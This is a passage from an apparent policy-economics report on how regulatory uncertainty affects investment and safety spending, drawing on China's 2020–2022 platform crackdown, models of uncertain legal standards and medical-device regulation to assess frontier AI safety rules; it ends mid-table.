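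The differences between industries may carry over better. Most industries invested less, but mining, oil and gas, and utility companies invested more for a time, possibly to finish projects before stricter rules arrived. They also cut research sharply. The exemption example for data centres predicted a similar rush, which an average across all AI spending would hide.

### The estimate of $202 billion lost in 2025

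The International Chamber of Commerce's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* (2026) estimates that policy uncertainty reduced business investment by $202 billion in 2025 across ten economies that include the United States, China and a group of four EU countries. The ICC commissioned the estimate from the consultancy Oxford Economics. The United States lost the most in dollar terms, $74 billion, though an AI investment boom partly masked the loss. For 2026, the estimates range from a further fall of $380 billion if uncertainty surges again to a gain of $252 billion if policy becomes clearer.

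Oxford Economics' *The Cost of Uncertainty* (2026) estimates how investment moved with policy-uncertainty indices in the past, then uses that relationship to calculate how much higher investment would have been without the 2025 surge in uncertainty. If part of the historical relationship reflects weak economies rather than uncertainty, as Akey and colleagues argue, so does part of the $202 billion estimate. Oxford Economics also calls the investment "lost or delayed", so some of it may still arrive later.

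The total is also weak evidence about technology rules, because erratic tariffs caused most of the surge. Trade research supports the distinction between strict and unpredictable policy. Ostry (2026) reports a finding that unpredictable trade policy can reduce foreign direct investment about three times as much as tariffs do. For AI, the ICC figure is best treated as a reason to look for an effect, but it can't show how much an unsettled safety law costs.

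### Why the AI Uncertainty Index measures something else

*The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, February 2026) presents an index based on news coverage. Reyes started with 34,187 articles that a news database had tagged as being about artificial intelligence. He kept those from leading newspapers and news agencies in the United States, Britain and the euro area that had a word from each of three groups, for AI, the economy and uncertainty. None of the groups is about policy, so an article about whether chatbots will replace accountants can count even if it doesn't mention a law.

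The index rose when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Only the executive order was a government action. *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, written by Reyes for Britain's Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), contrasts this uncertainty with uncertainty about interest rates, inflation or government policy. AI uncertainty is about how fast the technology will advance and whose jobs it will change.

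The effects differ too. Reyes (2026) finds in *Uncertainty*, an August policy brief, that an unexpected rise in the index lowers average hourly earnings by about 0.1% and hours worked by nearly 0.2%, while employment and industrial production stay close to normal. He thinks the prospect of automation weakens workers' position in pay bargaining, and he concludes that firms postponing costly investment is not the main mechanism. Citing the index as proof that AI regulation deters investment is therefore a misreading.

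Adding a fourth group of words such as "regulation" and "Congress" would not be enough to fix this. Reyes's uncertainty words include "risk", which appears in almost any article about a safety law because such laws are meant to reduce risk. Newspaper coverage of even a stable law on catastrophic risk would therefore register as uncertainty.

Language models can reduce such mistakes because they can judge what an article is about. Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, used one to score about 5 million newspaper articles for geopolitical risk, which produced fewer false positives than keywords had. *RAUI* (Ghomi and Hurtado) offers a method for building an uncertainty index on any topic. A researcher could use either approach to track AI policy, but the index would still follow the attention of journalists, who write far more about AI than they did a few years ago. It would also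 provide only one monthly figure for the whole industry.

### Building a measure from legal events

A regulator can avoid relying on news coverage by recording what governments did. Gavriilidis and colleagues' list of events is a good model, and AI safety rules are still few enough for a small team to cover every important one. Each entry should state the date of the event, the date the change takes effect, the duty it changes, the firms it covers, whether it makes the duty stricter or looser, and whether the government published its reasons.

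Four figures then describe how predictable the rules have been:

- **Number of changes** to a duty in a year.
- **Reversals of direction**, such as a loosening that follows a tightening.
- **Days of notice** between the public announcement of a change and the day it binds firms.
- **Share with published reasons**, meaning an explanation specific enough to help a firm predict the next decision.

Suppose a country has a rule that developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and its log for one year looks like this:

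| Date | Event | Direction | Days of notice | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Legislature cuts the deadline to 3 days | Stricter | 180 | Yes |
| May 10 | Regulator suspends the cut | Looser | 0 | No |
| September 1 | Regulator restores the cut | Stricter | 30 | Yes |
| November 1 | Regulator clarifies what counts as an incident | Neutral | 60 | Yes |

The country made four changes, reversed direction twice, and gave reasons for three of the changes. The median notice was 45 days and the shortest was zero. A neighbour that gave 180 days' notice, cut its own deadline to 3 days and then kept it there would have one change and no reversals. Both countries end the year with the same deadline, so their rules are equally strict, but a developer would have found it much harder to plan in the first country.

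Reporting the four figures separately is better than adding them up, because any weights would be arbitrary and a single score would hide the shortest notice, which may be what firms fear most. The log should also separate tightening from loosening, because fear of each holds back a different kind of spending.

Proposals need their own series because a log of enacted law would miss the bills in Congress to override state AI laws, and those bills may be the main reason to doubt that the state laws will last. *Quantifying Deregulation and its Economic Effects* (Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello, 2026) separates news of deregulation from news of new regulation, and distinguishes advocacy and proposals from enacted measures. An AI log could do the same and include only proposals that pass a fixed test, such as a committee vote or sponsors from both parties.

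A researcher could look for an effect on investment by comparing exposed and unexposed firms, as Baker and colleagues did. Developers on either side of California's revenue threshold, for example, face different rules in the same market. The researcher could also compare types of spending within a company, since a threat of repeal should delay test facilities more than data centres. With five to ten frontier developers in the country, neither comparison will give a precise estimate. The log is more useful for diagnosis, when read alongside the dates of AI companies' investment decisions.

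### Errors to expect

Coders will disagree about whether an event made the rules stricter or looser. New York's March 2026 rewrite of the RAISE Act, for example, loosened the law by lowering the penalties but tightened it by creating an oversight office. Recording each duty separately solves part of the problem. Two people should code every event without seeing each other's answers, and the team should publish how often they agreed.

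The amount of notice a researcher records depends on the starting date used. Developers who knew of the agreement to rewrite New York's law had 98 days to prepare before the governor signed the new text, but a researcher who counts from the signing would record none of those days. It is better to count from the first credible public announcement, because firms can begin to plan then, although someone has to decide which announcements are credible.

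A simple count of changes gives a corrected cross-reference the same weight as a ban on releasing a model. Gavriilidis and colleagues instead weighted each event by the newspaper coverage it added. This method relies on newspapers again, but only for a few days around each event. A team could instead rate each change's importance by how many developers it affects and whether it can stop a release.

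The log will also favour secretive governments, because it counts every clarification a regulator publishes but misses matters settled by telephone. Interviews with developers and their lawyers can uncover some of the unpublished decisions. The share of changes with published reasons is of limited help, because the total omits unrecorded decisions.

Periods without policy changes are harder to interpret, since uncertainty may be highest in the months before a court decides whether a law is valid. The log stays empty in those months because it measures policy volatility, which is only one cause of policy uncertainty. It should therefore also list pending decisions, such as court rulings and scheduled votes, with their expected dates. A short survey could measure how likely developers think each rule is to survive the next two years. In the test-facility example, the decision to build depended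 on that probability.

Akey and colleagues' objection also applies here, in a different form. A leap in what AI models can do may lead legislators to change the rules and developers to change their spending in the same month, even though neither change caused the other. The log should therefore record why each rule changed. Changes that follow from an election or a court's timetable can be unrelated to the latest model, so they give cleaner evidence of how policy affects investment than an emergency order issued after a dangerous capability appears.

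Finally, governments will respond to being scored. An agency that wants a good record can combine ten changes into one rule or attach the same paragraph of reasons to every decision. Counting each changed duty separately keeps combined rules from improving the score. Having outsiders judge whether the reasons would have helped a firm predict the decision makes repeating the same paragraph less useful to the agency.

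## What China's platform crackdown of 2020–2022 shows

In late 2020 China's government, which had mostly left its internet companies alone, became one of the world's most forceful regulators of them, then eased off two years later. Its main targets were platforms, companies that connect buyers, sellers and workers online, such as Alibaba in shopping, Tencent in games and messaging, Meituan in food delivery and Didi in ride-hailing. The episode is useful for studying how investors respond to sudden tightening, because the government's actions have clear dates and several researchers have measured what followed. But the crackdown's effects are hard to isolate, because China's COVID lockdowns, rising interest rates and a dispute with the United States over share listings fell in the same period.

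### What the government did and how much warning it gave

A company planning around a rule wants to know whether the law allows regulators to take a given action, when they might take it and what it would cost the company. The table rates how well an informed company could have predicted each of these.

| Date | Action | Legal basis | Timing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2020 | Shanghai Stock Exchange halts Ant Group's listing | Partly | No | No |
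| February 7, 2021 | Antitrust guidelines for platforms take effect | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| April 10, 2021 | Antitrust regulator fines Alibaba almost $2.8 billion | Yes | No | Partly |
| July 2, 2021 | Cyberspace regulator announces a review of Didi | Partly | By Didi, not by its investors | No |
| July 24, 2021 | Government bans for-profit tutoring in school subjects | No | Partly | No |
| August 30, 2021 | Games regulator cuts minors' play to about three hours a week | Yes | No | Partly |

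Ant Group, a finance company affiliated with Alibaba, was two days from the world's largest stock-market listing when the exchange stopped it. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, traces the conflict to 2018, when China's central bank was already drafting stricter capital rules for such companies. Banks supplied almost 98% of the money for the loans Ant arranged, so Ant carried little of the risk. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, ridiculed Chinese financial regulation in a speech on October 24, 2020. Nine days later, regulators published draft rules that required online lenders to fund at least 30% of their joint loans with banks, and the exchange halted the listing the next day. Ant had reason to expect tighter capital rules, but little reason to expect them that week, because the securities regulator had fast-tracked its listing.

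The government gave more warning of the antitrust guidelines than of its other measures. It published a draft on November 10, 2020, almost three months before the final text, and the guidelines applied a competition law that had been in force since 2008. Even so, Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and other internet companies lost a combined $260 billion in market value within two days of the draft, as Fortune (2020) reported.

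Alibaba was fined for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform, a practice its rival JD.com had complained about in 2015. The law allowed a fine of between 1% and 10% of the previous year's sales, and Alibaba paid 4%, so a lawyer could have estimated the amount. But the regulator had let the practice continue for five years and then finished its investigation in four months, when cases of this size could take years. It also made sixteen further requests, which were not legally binding and were too vague for Alibaba to know when it had met them.

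According to Zhang, the cyberspace regulator had reportedly urged Didi privately to complete a security review before it listed in New York. Didi listed anyway. Two days later the regulator announced an investigation, and it then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Data security laws already existed, but the rule requiring a review before a foreign listing came later. The investigation ended in 2022 with a fine of more than $1 billion. An analyst noted in a forum hosted by DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, that the regulator cited national security concerns but never fully explained them.

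Officials had criticised tutoring companies for months, so tighter rules were likely. But existing law let these companies make a profit, and few investors expected the government to turn them all into non-profits. The gaming limits tightened a 2019 rule and took effect with two days' notice. Game developers probably suffered more from the regulator's unannounced freeze on approving new games, which lasted from July 2021 to April 2022.

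### Why regulators did too little and then too much

Zhang, a legal scholar, argues that the earlier leniency led to the later severity. China's top leaders have great power but know little about any one industry, so they delegate to agencies whose officials depend on them for promotion. As long as the leaders wanted internet companies to grow, a strict official risked appearing disloyal, so agencies regulated lightly and reported few problems. Meanwhile, companies lobbied for favours, and censorship muffled complaints from merchants and drivers.

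Ma's speech, days before a huge listing, brought the problem to the leaders' attention. Once they demanded action, each agency had an incentive to be harsh, to show loyalty and to gain powers and staff. The antitrust bureau reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150 within five years. Chinese courts rarely overrule agencies and companies seldom sue, so little slowed the agencies down. Zhang contrasts this with the United States, where a federal judge dismissed two antitrust cases against Facebook in June 2021.

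In a 2024 interview with The Wire China, Zhang said the cycle continues because the damage to investors made regulators reluctant to act, which allows new problems to build up. Earlier Chinese campaigns had little lasting effect because companies had learned to expect them to end, so a harsh government can also lack credibility.

Zhang's account explains the size of the swings better than their timing. An investor who fully accepted it in September 2020 would have known that a campaign was possible, but could not have known that a speech would start it.

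### What share prices show

China's largest technology companies lost $823 billion in market value between their February 2021 peaks and that July, according to Fortune (2021). Alibaba lost nearly 80% of its value over two years, and Tencent lost more than 70% from its peak. Jiang, who reported those figures in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, blamed slower economic growth and the government's preference for hardware as well as the crackdown. Falls over such long periods also reflect other events, so they don't measure the effect of the crackdown alone.

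Event studies are more precise because they compare a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market's performance. City University of Hong Kong's *Regulating Big Tech in China*, which compares Chinese and American platforms, reports that the start of an antitrust investigation significantly reduced the target's market value. Yet investors did not treat Alibaba's record fine as bad news. An event study described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) interprets their reaction as relief that the uncertainty was over.

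That interpretation suggests that uncertainty cost Alibaba more than the penalty did. But investors may instead have feared a fine closer to 10% of sales and been relieved that it was smaller. JD.com's shares fell on the same news, possibly because investors thought the regulator would now turn to other companies, so ending the uncertainty for one company can increase it for rivals.

When agencies give few reasons, investors look for clues elsewhere. In May 2021 Meituan's chief executive posted an ancient poem about an emperor who suppressed dissent. Investors took it as criticism of the government, and the company lost $26 billion in market value in two days.

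### Why venture funding hit a record and then halved

Share prices reflect what investors think a company is worth, so venture capital, the money that specialised funds invest in young companies, is a better measure of new investment. Venture investment in China rose to a record $130.6 billion in 2021, the harshest year of the crackdown, about 50% more than in 2020, according to figures from the data firm Preqin reported by The Japan Times. Funds stopped investing for a few weeks that summer and then switched from internet businesses to semiconductors, robotics and business software.

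Venture capital funding for Chinese startups fell from $107 billion in 2021 to $57.4 billion in 2022, while the number of deals fell by only 14.4%, according to GlobalData's *Venture capital investment in China startups nosedives 46.4% in 2022* (2023).

The two firms' totals for 2021 differ by more than $23 billion because they count different things. GlobalData counts only deals with a disclosed value and revises its totals when late disclosures appear. Preqin's database also records venture debt and purchases of existing shares, and a provider that leaves these out will report a lower total. Chinese databases vary even more. Over the same two years, one listed 7,484 new companies and another listed 19,196. Comparing Preqin's figure for 2021 with GlobalData's for 2022 would give a fall of 56%, which is ten percentage points too large.

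Much of the fall in Chinese funding in 2022 was unrelated to Chinese regulation. Interest rates rose in most large economies, and GlobalData recorded funding falls of 40.8% in the United States, 38.2% in India and 24.3% in Britain. Chinese funding would have been about $63 billion if it had fallen at the American rate, and about $81 billion at the British rate. On this rough comparison, between $6 billion and $24 billion of China's $50 billion decline was specific to China.

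Even that part had two other causes besides the crackdown. One was the zero-COVID policy, under which the government used lockdowns to stamp out infections. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) dates a sudden stop in Chinese deals to early 2022, when lockdowns were common. The other was American pressure on Chinese companies to hand over audit documents or leave US stock exchanges, which threatened one of the main ways venture funds sell their stakes.

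Investors' choice of industry is more informative than the totals. MacroPolo's *Are China's VCs All In on Hard Tech?* (2024) examined more than 5,600 investments, worth $54 billion, that 40 leading private funds made between 2020 and 2023. In the second half of that period, the number of deals fell by 46% and their value by 54%. Education, finance and gaming start-ups received almost nothing, while hardware and other "hard tech" received a larger share. But because total value fell by more than half, an industry received more money than before only if its share more than doubled.

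Zhang (2024), in *High Wire*, credits the crackdown with steering investors towards these technologies. The crackdown was probably one of several causes. The move into chips accelerated in 2018, after the United States cut off exports to the Chinese telecom company ZTE, and China's 2021 economic plan promised more support for research.

### Did investors avoid the markets the guidelines covered?

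In *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues compared 168 industries in China, all facing the same economy. Six large platforms already had a strong presence in 41 of them, through their own businesses or their investments. The researchers counted investments in start-ups, excluding those by the six platforms, in the twelve months before the guidelines took effect and the twelve months after. They then compared the change in the 41 industries with the change in the other 127.

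They report that the guidelines left platform-heavy industries with 27% fewer investments and 19% fewer new companies than they would otherwise have had. These percentages are the raw coefficients of a logarithmic model, and converting them exactly gives declines of about 23% and 17%. The platforms also reduced their own investments. Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17% to 2.3%, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, closed its investment department.

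The simple averages look less dramatic. Platform-heavy industries received 3.4 investments a month before the guidelines and 3.1 afterwards, a statistically insignificant change, while the figure for the other industries rose from 3.8 to 5.2. The gap therefore widened mainly because platform industries missed the growth seen elsewhere. If an investor moved a deal from an online shop to a company in the comparison group, the method would count the move twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. Rong and colleagues limited this problem by leaving out industries the government heavily promoted, such as robots and new materials.

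The effect is also hard to attribute to the guidelines alone, because the year after February 2021 included the tutoring ban, the gaming limits and the Didi review, and the 41 industries included tutoring, games and ride-hailing. The timing is puzzling too, since share prices fell within two days of the draft, but venture investment in platform industries showed no significant drop until the final version three months later. The estimate is best read as the effect of the whole crackdown up to January 2022, a period that ended before the worst of the lockdowns and the rise in American interest rates.

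### Was it the strictness or the surprise?

Rong and colleagues suggest that investors feared regulatory uncertainty, but their data fit a simpler explanation equally well. The guidelines made it harder for platforms to buy start-ups, and selling to a platform was a common way for venture funds to collect their profits. Funds would have invested less for that reason even if everyone had known about the guidelines years earlier.

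The tutoring ban is the clearest case of a rule's strictness harming investment. With three years' notice, investors could have withdrawn their money in time, but nobody would have put new money into an industry about to lose the right to make a profit.

For comparison, China's Cybersecurity Law gave proper notice. The legislature passed it in November 2016, and it took effect seven months later. It imposed data security duties and required some companies to store data in China. Liu and colleagues compared the number of venture deals in China with that in nearly 70 other countries. In their main estimates, deals in internet and software companies were about 9% lower between the law's passage and its start date, and about 18% lower after that. Deals involving foreign investors fell the most, and deals in other industries rose.

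If investors had only been waiting to see the law, deals should have recovered once it took effect. The larger fall suggests that the duties deterred investors, or that vague wording left them unsure even then. But this evidence is weakened by a general slump in Chinese venture deals, which the researchers date to March 2016, eight months before the law passed.

Strict enforcement can also attract investment. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) found that after American antitrust field offices closed in 2013, venture funds invested significantly less in start-ups in the areas that had lost protection, apparently because large rivals could treat those start-ups unfairly. China's guidelines were supposed to protect small companies in the same way, but they did not bring in more investment. This suggests that something besides strictness affected investment.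 Unpredictability is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies measures it separately.

### The case against calling it a crackdown

A lecturer in Chinese studies at Leiden University, writing in the DigiChina forum, argued that "rectification" describes the campaign better than "tech crackdown". "Crackdown" suggests a temporary burst of severity, whereas he saw a permanent change in how the government treats companies it considers essential to its plans. He also objected to "tech", because the campaign hardly touched robotics, business software, semiconductors or biotechnology, and venture funding hit a record in 2021.

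He also denied that the crackdown came as a surprise. Work on two major data laws began in 2018, and in 2019 the cabinet published an agenda that outlined many of the later measures. The collapse of online peer-to-peer lending, which cost investors about 800 billion yuan, had already alarmed financial regulators. He conceded only that companies might not have expected the crackdown to be so intense.

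He is right about the scope, and the investment data support him. But platforms could still have been harmed despite the record funding of 2021. Another contributor to the forum, from the research firm Rhodium Group, reported that growth in new hiring at leading platform companies was down 50% in December 2021 from a year earlier, while technology companies elsewhere were hiring rapidly.

His argument about warning signs is weaker. In its annual work report in May 2020, the cabinet still promised an accommodating approach to platforms, so official documents gave companies conflicting signals. Alibaba might have learned from the 2019 agenda that exclusive contracts were risky, but the agenda would not have helped it predict when an investigation would start or what the company would have to do afterwards. A company needs that information to decide whether to invest now or wait.

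### How the government tried to win back investors

In January 2023 a senior financial regulator said the rectification of platforms' finance businesses was "basically complete", and Didi returned to app stores. The economy was weak after three years of COVID restrictions, so companies could have guessed that some relief was coming, but they could not tell how far it went. A fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the statement covered only finance, and that the agencies in charge of data and competition had announced nothing similar.

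Investors remained nervous even after a year of reassurance. In December 2023 share prices plunged when the games regulator published draft rules, although industry lawyers had already seen earlier versions. Zhang told The Wire China that the agency had not expected the plunge. During the crackdown, investors had learned to treat a draft as the first sign of a campaign.

The government has since relied more on written rules. *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (Guan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a new round of regulation that focuses on setting rules and making algorithms more transparent, whereas earlier rounds tried to curb platforms' expansion. A campaign against destructive price competition uses a published list of 49 prohibited practices, which authorities have been testing on hotels and restaurants since October 2025 (Caixin Global, *To Save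 Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition*, 2026). A platform can check its conduct against such a list, but the list is useful only if agencies do not punish conduct that isn't on it.

The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, goes further on paper by promising private companies equal access to markets and forbidding arbitrary fines and charges. But a company that believes an agency has broken the law must turn to the same courts that rarely overruled agencies during the crackdown, so the law makes a sudden campaign more embarrassing for the government but not much harder to carry out.

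Investment did not recover quickly. Venture funding was still depressed in 2023, according to MacroPolo's data, and in 2024 Zhang saw almost no new competitors to the big platforms. China's official statistics show that private investment in fixed assets slipped in 2023 and 2024 and fell faster in 2025, the year of the new law. A long property slump explains much of that decline, so it does not prove that the law failed. A revival in technology funding would not prove that the law worked either, because DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave investors a separate reason to return.

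### What carries over to frontier AI

Zhang expects Chinese regulators to treat AI as they once treated platforms. In 2023 they published strict draft rules for generative AI, weakened them within three months, and approved eleven companies within two weeks of the rules taking effect. She predicted that they would do too little, and she argues that this leniency should not reassure developers, because problems that regulators ignore can later set off a harsh campaign. The same could happen in any country where officials leave AI rules unenforced until a serious accident. American courts would probably limit an agency's overreaction, though developers might wait months for a ruling.

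Chinese venture funding reached a record in 2021 even as money shifted from shopping apps to chips. Similarly, a surprise restriction on training large models could push money into AI applications or data centres, and total AI investment might still reach a record that year. To judge the rule's effect on investment, a government needs to track spending on the specific activity the rule covers.

The size of the Chinese effects does not carry over to frontier AI safety rules. Venture funds hold small stakes in many companies and can leave an industry within weeks, while a frontier developer racing its rivals is less free to stop investing. China's campaign also targeted how companies made money, through merchant fees, exclusive contracts and paid lessons, whereas most AI safety laws so far require tests, reports and audits. In addition, the Chinese government wanted investors to support the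 country's AI companies, although some of them have since moved abroad.

The private warning to Didi is the part of the crackdown closest to frontier AI, where a regulator deals with a handful of companies and may prefer to settle matters quietly. If an agency privately asked a developer to postpone a model and the developer refused, its investors and rivals would learn of the agency's concern only when the penalty arrived. Publishing in advance the conditions for delaying a release would give investors and rivals the same warning as the developer. The agency should also announce when the case ends and which related investigations remain open, since Chinese companies had to guess at this in January 2023.

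## Whether unclear enforcement raises or lowers spending on safety

A company can be sure that a safety law will last and still not know what it must do to comply. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't specify how much testing is enough. In the test-facility example, the developer had a reason to wait because the rule itself might disappear. When the rule is in force and only its enforcement is unclear, a developer might test more than necessary as a precaution, or test less because it may never pay a penalty.

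### Two opposite effects

Calfee and Craswell worked out when unclear enforcement raises spending on safety and when it lowers it in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They consider a firm that must choose how careful to be before a court decides how careful it should have been. Their better-known article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, followed in 1986.

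Uncertainty gives this firm a reason to take less care, because it may escape liability even if it is careless. It can also lead the firm to take more care, because each extra precaution lowers the chance that the court will hold it liable. Earlier research on deterrence mostly overlooked the second effect. It assumed that the chance of punishment depended on how much effort the authorities put into enforcement, not on how serious the offence was.

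Let *x* be the risk a firm takes, *L*(*x*) the harm it can expect to cause other people, and *F*(*x*) the probability that a court finds *x* too risky. *L*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which the harm and the probability rise with the risk. If a liable firm must pay for all the harm, it will be more careful than is best for society when, at the best level of risk,

*F*′(*x*) × *L*(*x*) > [1 − *F*(*x*)] × *L*′(*x*)

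The left side is what the firm gains from a lower chance of liability when it reduces its risk slightly. The right side is the part of the reduction in harm that doesn't benefit the firm, because the firm might have escaped liability anyway. If the right side is larger, the firm takes too little care.

A firm can take too much care even when the court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict. Too little care is most likely when the best level of risk is close to zero, because the expected damages are then so small that the firm gains little by avoiding liability. Lawsuits after an AI catastrophe would probably fit that case. A company also can't pay more than it owns, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists among the reasons firms take too little care. A regulator that can penalise poor testing before any accident creates different incentives.

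### How many tests a firm runs

Suppose each safety test costs a firm 1, and a firm that runs too few pays a flat penalty of 20. If the firm knows that the regulator requires five tests, it runs five. Now suppose the regulator announces the requirement only after the firm has finished testing. The firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the number will be five, a 20% chance each of four and six, and a 10% chance each of three and seven. The last two columns give its expected cost, including penalties.

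| Tests | Chance of too few | Cost if the regulator always checks | Cost if it checks 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | **6** |
| 3 | 90% | 21 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 70% | 18 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 30% | 11 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 10% | 8 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 0% | **7** | 7 |

If the regulator always checks, the firm runs seven tests. The seventh costs 1 and lowers the chance of a penalty by ten percentage points, which saves the firm 2 on average. If the regulator checks 30% of the time, the firm runs no tests and risks the penalty. If it had known that the requirement was five tests, it would have run them, because they cost 5 and the expected penalty for running none is 6.

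In this example, an unclear requirement reduces testing only if the chance of a check is between 25% and 33%. Below 25%, the firm runs no tests even if it knows the requirement. Above 33%, it runs six tests, and above 50% it runs seven.

The effect also depends on how much the firm would test without any law. If it would run three tests anyway, it would run six even with a 30% chance of a check, because it would need only three more to make a penalty very unlikely. Vague rules may therefore lead developers that already test a lot to test more, and those that test little to give up on complying.

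### The shape of the penalty

The flat penalty causes the firm to run too many tests because it pays the same for missing the requirement by one test as for running none. Calfee and Craswell show that firms have no incentive to do too much if the penalty starts at zero and grows with the violation. In the example, if the regulator always checked and charged 2 for each missing test, the firm would run five tests, even without knowing the requirement.

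When authorities catch only some offenders, economists traditionally advise dividing the penalty by the chance of catching them. This works for the graduated fine: with a 30% chance of a check, a fine of about 6.7 per missing test again leads the firm to run five. But dividing the flat penalty in the same way raises it to 67, which leads the firm to run seven. Changing the standard is a less predictable remedy. Calfee and Craswell find that a slightly stricter standard can lead firms to take less care.

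The fines in state AI laws are too small to have much effect by themselves. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. At that rate, the company spends $1 million, Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, about every 27 minutes. Developers have more to fear from lawsuits, lost customers or an order blocking a model. A blocked release is close to a very large flat penalty, so if a regulator could block releases but did not explain how it would use that power, developers would probably overdo whatever they thought would satisfy it.

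Companies dislike vague standards whether or not the vagueness makes them take more care. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that greater uncertainty may slightly raise or lower a firm's effort, but the higher chance of a regulator's disapproval directly reduces its profit. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they link this harm to targeted enforcement, where a regulator is more likely to act against firms that depart further from the law. They think it explains why large corporations lobby for clarity and will even accept less favourable rules to get it. A developer's complaint about vague rules is therefore good evidence that vagueness costs it money, but it doesn't show that the developer is spending less on safety.

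### Telling safety work from legal protection

So far, the firm could avoid a penalty only by running tests. Suppose outside lawyers charge 3 for a file that will convince the regulator nine times out of ten that the testing was adequate. If the regulator always checks, the firm buys the file and runs no tests, because its expected cost is 5 (3 for the file plus a tenth of the penalty of 20), compared with 7 for running seven tests. If its accounts record both the file and tests as "compliance", an outsider would see spending fall from 7 to 3 but wouldn't see that testing had stopped.

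Something similar seems to happen in other industries. Many American laws reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance system. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that these systems reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they may be largely for show.

An assessor can start with where a company records each kind of spending, and then ask what the money changed.

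| Spending | Where to look | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, safeguards and security | Research and development costs, usually without a separate line | Did a result delay a release or change a safeguard? |
| Documentation | Split between research and administration | Could another engineer repeat the test from the record? |
| Lawyers | Administrative costs | Did they advise before the decision, or only defend it afterwards? |
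| Lobbying and campaigns | Lobbying reports and election filings | Which rule was the money meant to change? |

Published accounts rarely give this much detail, so the assessor would need internal records. A good check is to pick several tests at random and trace each from its budget to the decision it informed. Some useful tests change nothing because the model passes, so the assessor should also ask what the company would have done if the model had failed.

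Political spending can be hard to find in a company's accounts. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a campaign group opposed to AI regulation started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. If Brockman gave his own money, it won't appear in OpenAI's books. By October 2026, groups that favour AI safety had become major funders too. Their money may lead to better rules, but it isn't spending on safety work.

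### Evidence from medical research

Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite Stern's (2017) study of medical devices, *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*. US approval takes 7.2 months longer for the first device of a new kind than for later ones, or about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

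Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. Since the gap also shrinks when the regulator issues objective guidance, much of the delay probably arises because nobody has settled what evidence a company must provide. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, reports that the delay makes smaller companies less likely to go first.

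The first AI developer to build a model with a new dangerous ability could face a similar delay if it needed a regulator's approval, because it would have to help the regulator decide which tests are convincing. However, earlier studies of drugs found that companies that went first had an advantage with the regulator.

Strictness affects innovation as well. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied cases where the US Food and Drug Administration loosened its rules for some types of medical device but not others. The quantity and quality of new technology rose in the deregulated types relative to the rest, especially among small and inexperienced firms. Clear guidance might therefore recover only part of the innovation that a demanding approval process discourages.

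*Financial Health Economics* (Koijen, Philipson and Uhlig, 2016) examines the extra return investors demand for the risk that a government will intervene. Between 1961 and 2012, American health care shares returned about 5 percentage points a year more than a standard model of share prices predicts. The excess was 6.4 points for equipment makers and 5.4 for drug companies, but close to zero for health services. Koijen and colleagues interpret it as compensation for the risk that government decisions will destroy profits. Health care companies discuss government risk in their annual reports significantly more often than other companies do. Their shares also fell sharply when governments threatened to intervene, as during Clinton's attempted health reform in the 1990s.

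Their model implies that medical research and development would have more than doubled without this risk. The estimate depends on their interpretation of the extra return, and that interpretation is less certain than the return itself. With a simpler model of share prices, the return falls to 3.3 points and is no longer statistically significant.

An extra return of this size matters most for research that takes a long time to pay off. If investors normally require 8% a year, a payment of 100 in ten years is worth 46 today. If they require 13%, it is worth 29, a fall of more than a third. The same increase lowers the value of a payment due in two years by only 9%. AI models earn money much sooner than drugs, so the same risk would probably reduce spending on them by less.

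Neither Stern nor Koijen and colleagues measured spending on safety. Developing an AI model is the equivalent of developing a drug or device, and safety testing is the equivalent of clinical trials. Their results are a reason to expect that uncertainty would slow the development of new models, but they do not establish whether developers would test those models more or less.

### When a minimum standard changes safety investment

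Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, comes closer to the question with a model of one AI provider and several competing firms that use its technology, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms add safety training of their own and then compete for customers. They bear the cost of accidents such as bad legal advice. The provider can charge more for a safer model, but it receives only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little.

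A simplified example of one firm's decision shows what a minimum standard does. Suppose the AI saves the firm 300 in production costs. Each unit of safety data costs 1, and accidents cost 10,000 divided by the number of units. Without a standard, the firm buys 100 units. Data and accidents then cost it 100 each, leaving 100 of the saving for the firm and the provider to share.

| Minimum standard | What the firm does | Data and accidents | Left from the saving |
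|---|---|---|---|
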